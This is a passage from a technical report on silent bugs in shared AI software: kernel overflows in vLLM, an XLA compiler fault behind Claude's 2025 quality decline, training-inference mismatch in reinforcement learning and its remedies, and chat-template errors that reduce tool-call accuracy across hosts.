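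Among open models, BLOOM is the best example of a silent bug in shared code affecting a very large training run. Hugging Face and its research partners trained the 176-billion-parameter model with a combination of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. During the run, DeepSpeed's BF16 optimizer had a bug in gradient clipping that raised no error.

The effect of such an error is much harder to establish in a large model. Limozin and colleagues could train a small model three times with each combination of faults and compare the scores, but training BLOOM took 384 A100 chips three and a half months, or more than a million chip-hours, according to Yu and colleagues. Measuring the effect directly would require a second run of the same size without the fault, and a lab that has just fixed a bug has little reason to pay for one.

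## Faults in GPU kernels, compilers and inference engines

The DeepSpeed faults were in Python code that any user could have read. Kernels and compilers are lower-level code that most users never open, and a mistake there can go unnoticed until a model reaches a certain size or runs on a certain chip. Most of the public evidence comes from vLLM and other open engines. The best account from a closed lab is Anthropic's, which covers three faults that affected Claude in 2025.

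### Why low-level faults are hard to see

A GPU kernel usually doesn't check that an array index is within bounds, whereas Python raises an error if a program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list. The kernel calculates a memory address by multiplying and adding, then reads or writes at that address. If the address is wrong but still lies in memory that belongs to the program, the kernel keeps running without an error.

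Some kernels compute wrong memory addresses only when the data is large. Many kernels calculate positions with 32-bit integers, which take up less space on the chip than 64-bit ones. The largest unsigned (non-negative) 32-bit integer is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. A test with a small model and a few short prompts never comes near this limit.

Other faults depend on which requests share a batch, so a prompt that gave a bad answer may give a good one when an engineer retries it. The result can also depend on which threads finish first, as in a kernel race that ByteDance found. Changing a compiled program to display an intermediate result can make a fault disappear, because the compiler may then merge the operations differently.

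Because these faults appear only under specific conditions, the number of developers who have the faulty code is a poor measure of the damage. A developer is exposed if its software contains the fault. It triggers the fault if its models, chips and settings meet the conditions, and it suffers harm if the wrong numbers degrade a model, corrupt an answer or compromise someone's privacy. For example, everyone with an affected version of PyTorch was exposed to the summation bug that OpenAI found, but probably few triggered it.

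Exposure is the easiest of these to establish, because version numbers are often public. Harm becomes known only if someone notices it, traces it to the software and publishes the result.

### Bug reports from five engines

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 929 bugs that users had reported by December 2024. The bugs were in vLLM, DeepSpeed's inference code, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and two engines that also run on laptops and phones, llama.cpp and MLC-LLM.

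| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature fails while the engine keeps running | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| Engine hangs | 35 | 4% |
| Internal error that nothing detects | 12 | 1% |

The numbers add up to 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. Liu and colleagues use the term "silent error" only for the last row. In one example, a conversion tool in llama.cpp accepted a broken model file and produced a new one without warning. Many of the 122 cases of unexpected output were also silent errors in the wider sense.

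In 102 of those cases the fault changed the text itself. It produced garbled characters in 37 cases, meaningless text in 20, answers of abnormal length in 15 and endless repetition in 13. A user could notice all of these by reading one answer. In the remaining 17 cases, two set-ups that should have produced the same output did not, so someone had to compare their outputs to notice the fault.

Users probably overlook many wrong results that developers later find in the code. Jiang and colleagues found that 41% of the vLLM repairs they examined concerned wrong results. Liu and colleagues, who studied user reports, found 13%, or 18% among faults that appeared while a model was loading or running. The two samples also differ in other ways.

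The most common cause was an incorrectly programmed algorithm, with 184 cases. An early version of vLLM, for instance, implemented rotary embeddings incorrectly, so its answers differed from the original model's. Another 138 bugs came from code that did not work properly on a particular chip or its software. Users reported only 17 numerical errors, such as overflow or division by zero, although several of the best-documented silent faults are of this kind.

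Liu and colleagues also found that the engines had similar mixtures of bugs, with a correlation between any two engines above 0.9 for symptoms and above 0.5 for causes. This is weak evidence that engines share faults, because two engines with no code in common would also show a high correlation if most of the reports for both were about crashes. The study did not trace individual faults from one engine to another, and it left out closed engines.

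### An overflow in vLLM's Mamba kernel

AI21 Labs was training one of its Jamba models, which combine attention with Mamba layers. The model had 3 billion weights and was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and learns to favor the answers that score above the group's average. vLLM generated the answers, and some of its log probabilities differed from those of the training software by much more than the small gaps that are normal even when neither program has a defect.

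vLLM stores each conversation's Mamba state in a numbered slot in one large block of memory. To find a slot, the kernel multiplied its number by 89,600, the distance from the start of one slot to the start of the next. It did this in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic:

- Slot 47,934 starts at 47,934 × 89,600 = 4,294,886,400, which fits.
- Slot 47,935 should start at 47,935 × 89,600 = 4,294,976,000. This exceeds 2³², or 4,294,967,296, by 8,704, so the result wraps round to 8,704.

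Position 8,704 is inside slot 0, so the kernel overwrote part of that slot with the new state and left the old state in slot 47,935. This one mistake could damage two conversations. The GPU raised no error because both addresses were valid.

AI21's server had 69,776 slots. The fault affected the 21,841 slots numbered 47,935 and above, about 31% of the total. A server with fewer than 47,936 slots of this size would never have shown the fault. Small models are more at risk because they leave more of the chip's memory free for slots.

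According to Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of the company's blog posts, the engineers first isolated the problem from the rest of the reinforcement-learning system. Such a system has many other possible sources of error, including the step that copies new weights from the training software to the engine. They then noticed that the errors came in spikes with a regular structure, which ordinary rounding would not produce, and tried different configurations until they traced the spikes to high slot numbers. The threshold strongly supports the explanation, since 2³² divided by 89,600 is 47,934.9.

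vLLM had adapted this kernel from the public code of Mamba's inventors. Hugging Face's *mamba-ssm* is another imported copy of the inventors' kernels. Having the same code is not enough to trigger this fault, however. The overflow also needs a cache with tens of thousands of numbered slots, which an inference engine has but a program that runs one batch at a time may not. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face copy could fail in a similar way.

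Other Mamba code has spread too. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.mamba_ssm* documents a kernel in Megatron Core with nearly the same parameters as one in vLLM. This is not the kernel with the overflow. But the similarity suggests that the Megatron Core and vLLM versions have a common origin, so a mistake in the original could have reached both a training library and an inference engine.

Only developers who served models with the first version of Mamba on an affected release of vLLM were exposed to the fault AI21 encountered. Many hybrid models use other mechanisms. According to PyTorch, MiniMax-Text-01 uses Lightning Attention and Qwen3-Next uses Gated Delta Net, so neither needs the faulty kernel. AI21 is the only developer known to have triggered the fault. The known harm is to its training runs, in which the model learned partly from answers generated with corrupted states. There is no public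 evidence that the fault damaged a released model.

AI21 found a second fault in vLLM while training its Jamba Reasoning 3B model, which sometimes produced gibberish with high confidence. Gardin's *One token to corrupt them all* traces the fault to how vLLM classified new requests when memory was short, which could corrupt their states. His team wrote a script that compared outputs and measured how often they failed.

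Reinforcement learning probably helped the company find both faults. This kind of training computes the probability of every token twice, in separate programs, so a corrupted state appears as a measurable difference between the two values. A company that only served the model would have seen an occasional strange answer, which users might have blamed on the model.

### One user's data in another user's answer

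An overflow in a different vLLM kernel could expose private data. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a fault in the kernel for activation functions, which are simple functions a model applies between matrix multiplications.

In many models, the preceding layer outputs 2d numbers for each token. The kernel applies the activation function to half of them and multiplies the results by the other half, leaving d numbers. It finds a token's data by multiplying the token's position in the batch by 2d. If d is 16,384, the data for token 131,072 should start at 131,072 × 32,768 = 2³², which wraps around to 0 in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic. The kernel then reads the numbers for token 0, which may belong to someone else's request, and the model continues its calculation with them. With other values of d, the kernel may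 start in the middle of one token's data and run on into the next.

According to NVD, a user could receive part or all of another user's result. This would be rare, because the engine would have to process more than 131,000 tokens in a single pass, or the model would need an even larger d than in the example.

MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the full catalogue record, lists every version before 0.27.0 as affected and rates the fault 5.3 out of 10. The possible loss of confidentiality is high, but an attack would be complicated and hard to automate. A demonstration of the fault exists. The record links to the original report (#42860) and the repair (#49660) on GitHub.

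Many people were exposed, including everyone who installed NVIDIA's training package 26.06, which included vLLM 0.20.1. The public records don't identify anyone who triggered the fault in a real service or any user whose data leaked. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73558 vllm* (2026) shows that the company began tracking the problem on the day of publication, but it lists no affected product.

A leak of this kind could easily go unnoticed, because the person who receives a stranger's text may assume the model made it up, and the person whose data leaked sees nothing unusual. The lack of known victims is therefore only modest evidence that nobody was harmed.

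The release notes for vLLM 0.27.0 gave developers no indication that the repair was urgent. They cover 561 code changes, and the repair's number appears only in the list of first-time contributors.

Similar mistakes have turned up elsewhere:

- A vLLM kernel that unpacks compressed models in the GGUF format cut the size of its data down to 32 bits. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), it then processed only part of the data and left the rest of the output unfilled. On a server with several customers, that part could contain leftovers from GPU memory.
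- ONNX Runtime, an engine that Microsoft develops, calculated positions in a table of token data with signed 32-bit integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647. Google's Gemma 4 has a table of 262,144 rows with 8,960 numbers each. ONNX Runtime's *Fix int32 overflow in CUDA Gather kernel for large tensors* explains that any token numbered 239,674 or higher went past the limit. That is about 9% of the vocabulary.

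The ONNX Runtime fault caused a crash because the overflow produced an address outside the program's memory. An unsigned overflow is more likely to wrap around to a valid address, as in the Mamba kernel, and a fault that doesn't crash the program is far harder to find.

### The compiler fault that affected Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults. Anthropic serves Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It offers the models through its own API (the interface that other companies' programs use), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

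| Fault | Where it was | Models affected | Amazon and Google's services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Anthropic's routing | Sonnet 4 | Slightly affected |
| Rare tokens got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in English answers | A wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not affected |
| The most likely token could disappear | XLA, the compiler for TPUs | Haiku 3.5; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not affected |

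Only the compiler fault was in shared code. It involved top-p sampling, for which Claude's threshold is usually 0.99 or 0.999. To apply the threshold, the engine has to rank the tokens. Claude's models are spread over many chips, so an exact ranking requires moving data between chips. Anthropic instead used approximate top-k selection, which quickly finds most of the k highest values in a list.

TensorFlow has a public version of this operation, *tf.math.approx_max_k*, which is optimised only for TPUs, and JAX offers it too. Its default target is to find 95% of the true top k. One way to approximate the top k is to divide the list into groups and keep only the highest value in each. Suppose eight scores are split into the pairs (9, 2), (7, 8), (3, 1) and (6, 4). The highest values are 9, 8, 3 and 6, so the approximate top three are 9, 8 and 6. The true top three include 7 instead of 6, but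 7 was dropped because it shared a pair with 8. The highest score overall can never be dropped this way, because it is also the highest in its group. The approximation should therefore lose only less likely tokens, which hardly affects the quality of the text.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but XLA converted some operations to FP32 because TPUs handle that format faster. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely. For example, a probability of 0.599 becomes about 0.598 in BF16. If one operation takes 0.599 as the maximum and a second looks for a BF16 value at least that high, the second operation finds none. XLA was working as designed, since its default settings allow the extra precision. Anthropic added a workaround.

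In late August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that dealt with the difference in precision, and removed the workaround, which it considered no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in XLA's approximate top-k operation. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token, leaving only less likely ones to sample from.

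Whether the bug appeared depended on details that should have made no difference, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm.

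Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault. The often-quoted 16% is the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of the routing fault.

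Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its benchmark scores changed little, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). The program Anthropic had published for the XLA bug only printed its results, so someone had to judge whether they were right.

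Anthropic switched to exact top-k selection, which it found had become faster, and moved more of the calculation to FP32. It also worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler, which helps other users of the operation.

Any developer that used approximate top-k on TPUs with an affected version of XLA was exposed to the bug, possibly including some that had never heard of Anthropic's problem. Anthropic itself was exposed during the months when the workaround hid the bug. It is the only developer publicly known to have been affected. The fault appeared only with certain combinations of batch size and model, and only if nothing in the developer's own code happened to protect against it. Few other developers may have met all these conditions, and some may have met them without finding out. Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, even though it had millions of users who could complain and engineers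 who could rewrite its sampling code. A small company would have had fewer complaints to go on and might have concluded that its model was weak.

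## When training and serving software disagree about the same model

Training software and an inference engine can assign different probabilities to the same text, even when they use the same weights. This is called a training-inference mismatch, and the disagreement that exposed AI21's overflow was an extreme case. In reinforcement learning, a mismatch can make a run collapse after hundreds of steps of apparent progress, even when both programs are correct.

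Most published experiments use open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Closed labs also rely on reinforcement learning, but they have published little about how they deal with the mismatch between training and serving software.

### Why two correct programs disagree

Generating answers takes a lot of computing time in reinforcement learning, so developers use a fast engine such as vLLM or SGLang for it. The engine produces one token at a time, while the training software processes the finished answer all at once and keeps intermediate results for the backward pass. These two jobs suit different kernels, which round numbers differently.

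Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) used vLLM to generate answers and PyTorch's FSDP to train. The two programs gave similar probabilities for most tokens, but for certain tokens one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

Batch size and the number of chips also affect rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that the serving engine often splits each matrix over several chips while FSDP multiplies it whole, so the partial sums combine differently. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different.

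### The ratio and the gradient

Let p be the probability that the training software gives to a token, and q the probability that the engine gave when it generated the token. The gap for token t is δₜ = log pₜ − log qₜ. Since the log probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, the ratio for a whole answer y of T tokens is

W = p(y)/q(y) = exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

Suppose the gap is 0.0005 for every token, so that a token with a probability of 50% in the engine has 50.025% in the training software. Over 4,000 tokens the gaps add up to 2, and the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Gaps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.03, and the ratio would stay within a few percent of 1. A small bias can therefore do far more harm than random errors of the same size.

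The ratio matters because the model learns from an average over sampled answers. Each answer has an advantage, A, which is positive if the answer scored above the average for its question. The policy gradient is the average of A × ∇log p(y), where ∇log p(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely. This average is correct only if answers occur as often as p implies. They come from q, so an answer that the engine produces twice as often as p implies gets twice the influence it should.

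Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by W:

Σ p(y) × A × ∇log p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × A × ∇log p(y)

The q's cancel, so the average over many answers is right. But a batch contains a limited number of answers, and one with a weight of 7.4 counts as much as seven ordinary ones, so a few such answers can dominate an update.

Truncated importance weighting therefore replaces W with min(W, C), where the cap C is often 2 or 3. A related method, masking, discards any answer whose weight is above the cap. With a cap of 3, the answer in the example gets a weight of 3 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both methods make updates steadier but introduce some bias.

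Many libraries apply the cap to each token instead of the whole answer. In the example, each token's ratio is 1.0005, so the cap never takes effect and the weights have almost no effect. Token weights correct for the mismatch in each token's probability, but not for the mismatch in the probability of the text before it.

A fixed cap on tokens also treats them unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a token's ratio equals

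p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

where ε is the gap between the two programs in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If exp(ε) is 2, a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 1.9, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.01. The same disagreement between the programs looks large for an unlikely token and negligible for a likely one, so a fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues cap exp(ε) instead. Their method had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

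In one trained mixture-of-experts model, a few tokens had such extreme ratios that, with exact weighting, the theoretical limit on the gradient's error was over 20 times the limit for random error without any correction.

### Changing the number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the root cause of the mismatch is the coarse rounding of BF16, the usual format for training large models. When they switched both programs to FP16, the mismatch over whole answers became about 24 times smaller.

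To test the effect on training, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on such problems. They ran the test in two libraries, verl and Oat:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
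| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masking of whole answers | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow to learn |
| Both programs in FP16 | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The FP16 model also scored 39% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 34% for the best BF16 method. FP16 did not slow training, whereas the corrections increased the computation by about 25% because they needed an extra forward pass. FP16 also did better in further tests with a 14-billion-weight model and a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Its main drawback is its narrower range, which Qi and colleagues acknowledge could cause overflows in extremely large models.

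Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) examines a simpler task. The developers of TRL rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for ending its answers as soon as possible, which a working set-up should teach it within 100 steps. With the default settings it did not learn. They then varied the formats and the learning rate:

| Format of stored weights | Training arithmetic | vLLM | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
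|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

The second row failed because of a safety limit in GRPO, even though its training arithmetic was more precise than the first row's. To stop one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when it was generated. If the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token may stop contributing to the gradient. With FP32 on one side and BF16 on the other, rounding alone could push the ratio out of range, so training ignored tokens whose probabilities had not really changed. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping". By step 50, the difference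 in precision had changed the ratio by more than 10% for about a quarter of the tokens.

The developers confirmed the explanation by removing the precision gap from the ratio while still computing the gradient in FP32. The model then learned.

Hugging Face concludes that training fails when the two sides use different precision and the learning rate is too low to overcome the gap. The fifth row doesn't fit, because everything there was in BF16. Rounding probably erased the updates. Near a weight of 1, BF16 values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so an update of about 0.000001 disappears. Qi and colleagues also had a stable run with the engine in FP32 and training in BF16, although generation was nearly three times slower. Using the same format on both sides is a sensible rule, but it isn't always sufficient or necessary.

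### Making the two programs agree exactly

Removing the mismatch provides the clearest evidence that the mismatch itself causes collapses. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a small inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training software. Its log probabilities match those from training in every bit.

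The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, twice on mathematics problems, using a basic policy gradient and no correction. One run generated its answers with vLLM and the other with VeXact. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. Each run used a single random seed, but smaller GRPO experiments with three seeds gave the same ranking.

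Those GRPO experiments used a model with 1.7 billion weights and tested both common ways of obtaining a token's old probability. When the training software recomputed the probability, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. When the engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93.

Using the engine's own probabilities failed because the gradient still came from the training software. An update that makes a good token more likely in one program can make it less likely in the other. In a short test without VeXact, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when VeXact was used.

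Truncating token weights at 2 and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch together prevented the collapse without exact agreement, and came close to VeXact's results. VeXact is still useful for choosing those limits, because it shows what training would look like without mismatch.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that two large open-source projects, vLLM and TorchTitan, also achieved exact agreement while training Qwen3 1.7B on school-level mathematics problems. The teams checked every kernel call in the forward pass, used vLLM's kernels for both training and serving, and wrote the missing backward passes. Over 100 steps, the model learned faster and reached a higher reward than with ordinary kernels. But the run was 2.4 times slower, partly because it used no compiler. It also kept two copies of the model code, so a small change to either could bring the mismatch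 back.

### The cost of batch invariance

Exact agreement depends on batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position in the batch. Such a kernel adds numbers in a fixed order, so it can't use the fastest method for each batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab published a widely used set of batch-invariant kernels in September 2025. With these kernels, Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, at an overhead of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). SGLang's developers reduced the overhead to about 34%. The slowdown can be larger in serving. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. vLLM has since released faster kernels for its batch-invariant mode, so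 these figures may overstate the current overhead.

Batch invariance only makes a single engine's results consistent with each other. It doesn't make vLLM's results match FSDP's unless both use the same kernels. Even within one engine, consistency can be incomplete. *Vosti* (2026) reports that logits still changed in both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode when the researchers varied factors such as batch size, how prompts were split into chunks and the reuse of cached text.

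These differences are rarely random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes repeated runs that matched bit for bit when the chip type, software versions, kernels and the way the work was split among chips stayed the same. A developer who controls all of these can avoid some of the variation without special kernels, although a busy server can't easily keep its batch size constant.

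### Where the remedies conflict

Corrections leave a gap between the model a developer trains and the one users get. Qi and colleagues point out that importance weighting improves the model as the training software runs it, but users get their answers from the inference engine. Using FP16 or making the two programs agree exactly reduces that gap.

Corrections can also work against one cause of the mismatch and fail against another. Many systems let the engine continue generating with old weights while training moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the total gap into two parts:

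log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Part of the disagreement comes from outdated weights and part from differences in arithmetic. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained on number puzzles for 40 steps, using either an engine that stored its weights in eight bits or one that kept its original weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training.

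| Correction | Accuracy with eight-bit engine | Accuracy with outdated engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Score centering takes each token's gradient and subtracts the average gradient over the tokens the engine might have chosen. On its own, it fully repaired the damage from eight-bit arithmetic but helped much less with outdated weights. A correction that worked in someone else's experiment may therefore be the wrong one for a library's own set-up.

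Researchers also disagree about whether the arithmetic is the real problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a failure of optimization that develops during training, and stabilises runs by adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer. Li and colleagues found that the part caused by arithmetic stayed roughly constant, but they kept their runs short to avoid collapse, and Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. A small, steady numerical difference may make a run unstable, and the instability may then enlarge the mismatch. In that case, a lower learning rate and closer arithmetic could both help. The VeXact comparison shows that removing the numerical difference can be enough, but it doesn't rule out other remedies.

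### Tokens and chat templates

The two programs can also represent the same text with different tokens. A serving engine might generate "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able". If it passes only the text to the training software, the tokenizer there may encode the word as a single token. Training then adjusts the probability of a token that the model never generated. Passing the token IDs instead of the text avoids this.

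Token IDs don't prevent mismatches between chat templates. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can seriously degrade if the format used in reinforcement learning differs from the released product's template by a missing newline or an extra space. After every generation step, the Laguna developers rebuild the conversation with the production template and check that it exactly matches the text from training.

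A case involving Moonshot's Kimi K2 shows how much damage a template error can do. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results for tool calls, the structured requests with which a model asks a program to do something, such as run a search. Moonshot's own service made about 1,300 valid calls in a test of 4,000 requests. The same model on vLLM 0.11.0 made 218. There were three causes:

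- Kimi's template needed an instruction to add the markers that open the model's turn. Kimi's code accepted it only as an unnamed extra option, and vLLM discards such options for security reasons. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM's code for reading tool calls expected identifiers in an exact format and discarded otherwise valid calls that used a slightly different one.

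vLLM reported no error when it dropped the template option. Its strictness was deliberate, and Kimi's template worked on Moonshot's own service, so testing either one alone would not have exposed the problem. Moonshot corrected the files it distributes with the model, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempts. Most of the remaining errors involved tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component that restricts which tokens the model can produce, which vLLM lacked at the time.

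Similar mistakes can happen when a developer moves a model from training to its own servers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends sending at least one real request through the whole serving system before release, because a server with the wrong settings can receive a reasonable tool call and never carry it out.

### One model at different hosts

Moonshot's test was part of a wider effort to compare companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. One measure is the share of attempted tool calls that have a valid format. The latest host-by-host results date from 15 November 2025:

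| Host or engine | Valid calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

For K2 0905, vLLM, SGLang and four hosts, including Baseten and Volc, all scored between 72% and 76%, while most others scored close to 100%. Their similar scores suggest that the four hosts used standard engines without the component that restricts tool calls, but Moonshot does not list the hosts' software, so this is unconfirmed. The results for K2 Thinking differ enough that a host's score on one model does not reliably predict its score on another.

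A second measure checks how closely each host's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool. Because the model samples tokens randomly, even Moonshot's own service scored only about 84% against itself for K2 0905, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. All of Groq's calls had a valid format, which shows that a host can pass the first check and still run a noticeably different version of the model.

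Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many complaints about K2 Thinking to wrong temperature and top-p settings, but also reports subtler differences across many hosts. The new test includes images and long mathematical answers. Long answers can reveal cache faults that short ones don't. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models and helps fix vLLM and SGLang directly.

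In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on five engines and on Transformers, with the same prompts, number format and type of chip. On one set of mathematics problems, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.9% with the engine Ollama and 78.5% with Transformers, while its scores with vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp were all within 0.3 points of the Transformers score. The large gap therefore came from particular engines. The researchers trace such gaps partly to default settings for processing logits.

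Hosts may also save money by using fewer bits. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 services that offered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and found overall quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6. Six services with eight-bit or "Turbo" versions scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test than those using BF16. However, services can give different answers without giving worse ones. *DiFR* (2025), an audit of five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, notes that a different tokenizer or chat template can produce the same signs of deviation as a real loss of quality.

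### Shared instability and shared repairs

Most open reinforcement-learning libraries use vLLM or SGLang to generate text and FSDP, Megatron or DeepSpeed to train the model. The mismatch comes from combining the two, so projects that have copied no code from each other can have the same unstable runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance reported four failed runs with Qwen3-14B. They tried the usual remedies for unstable training without success before they suspected the mismatch.

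Many projects had the same problem, so they could use the same fix. Yao and colleagues published their version of truncated importance weighting on 5 August 2025, and by 22 August slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF had adopted it. The masking method from Liu, Li and colleagues reached verl and slime in October. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used a variant that measures the average gap per token in each answer, so that long answers are not penalised for their length. The company Cognition also masks whole answers for its coding model SWE-grep.

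This was much faster than the fix for the loss-averaging mistake, which verl made more than a year after the mistake became widely known. A collapsing run is easier to notice than a slightly wrong average. A library can also add importance weighting in one place, and everyone who upgrades can then turn it on.

However, a widely shared correction that reduces the influence of tokens with large mismatches may hide the fault causing those mismatches. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to training models that generate images, describes such a fault in the engine vllm-omni. The engine calculated position encodings from the number of real tokens instead of the padded length, so later tokens got the wrong positions. This caused an unusually large mismatch at the first step, before training had changed any weights. verl-omni corrected its own code, but in June 2026 the standard version of vllm-omni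 still had the fault.

Even after the correction, a tiny mismatch remained because vLLM and PyTorch used different attention kernels. Developers therefore need to know how much disagreement is normal for their combination of programs. Swift's *training inference mismatch* describes an option in that training library that records the mismatch without correcting it. When the programs should give bitwise-equal results, any difference is a reason to look for a fault.

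## Security flaws and tampered packages in shared software

Attackers can turn shared software against its users in two main ways. A vulnerability is a mistake in the code that an attacker can exploit, usually after connecting to a machine that runs it. A tampered package contains code that an attacker added. Users install the package themselves, often through an automatic update, so the attacker does not have to connect to their machines.

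An accidental bug does harm only when a developer's model, chips and settings happen to trigger it, so it affects developers at different times and misses many. An attacker can look for vulnerable machines, choose when to attack, and hit many at once. The overflow in vLLM that could leak one user's data to another is a borderline case, because it counts as a vulnerability but would be hard to exploit deliberately.

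Most public evidence comes from open-source projects and from security companies that sell protection against the problems they report. Evidence about closed labs is mainly indirect and concerns a breach at one of their suppliers.

### Why pickle is unsafe on a network

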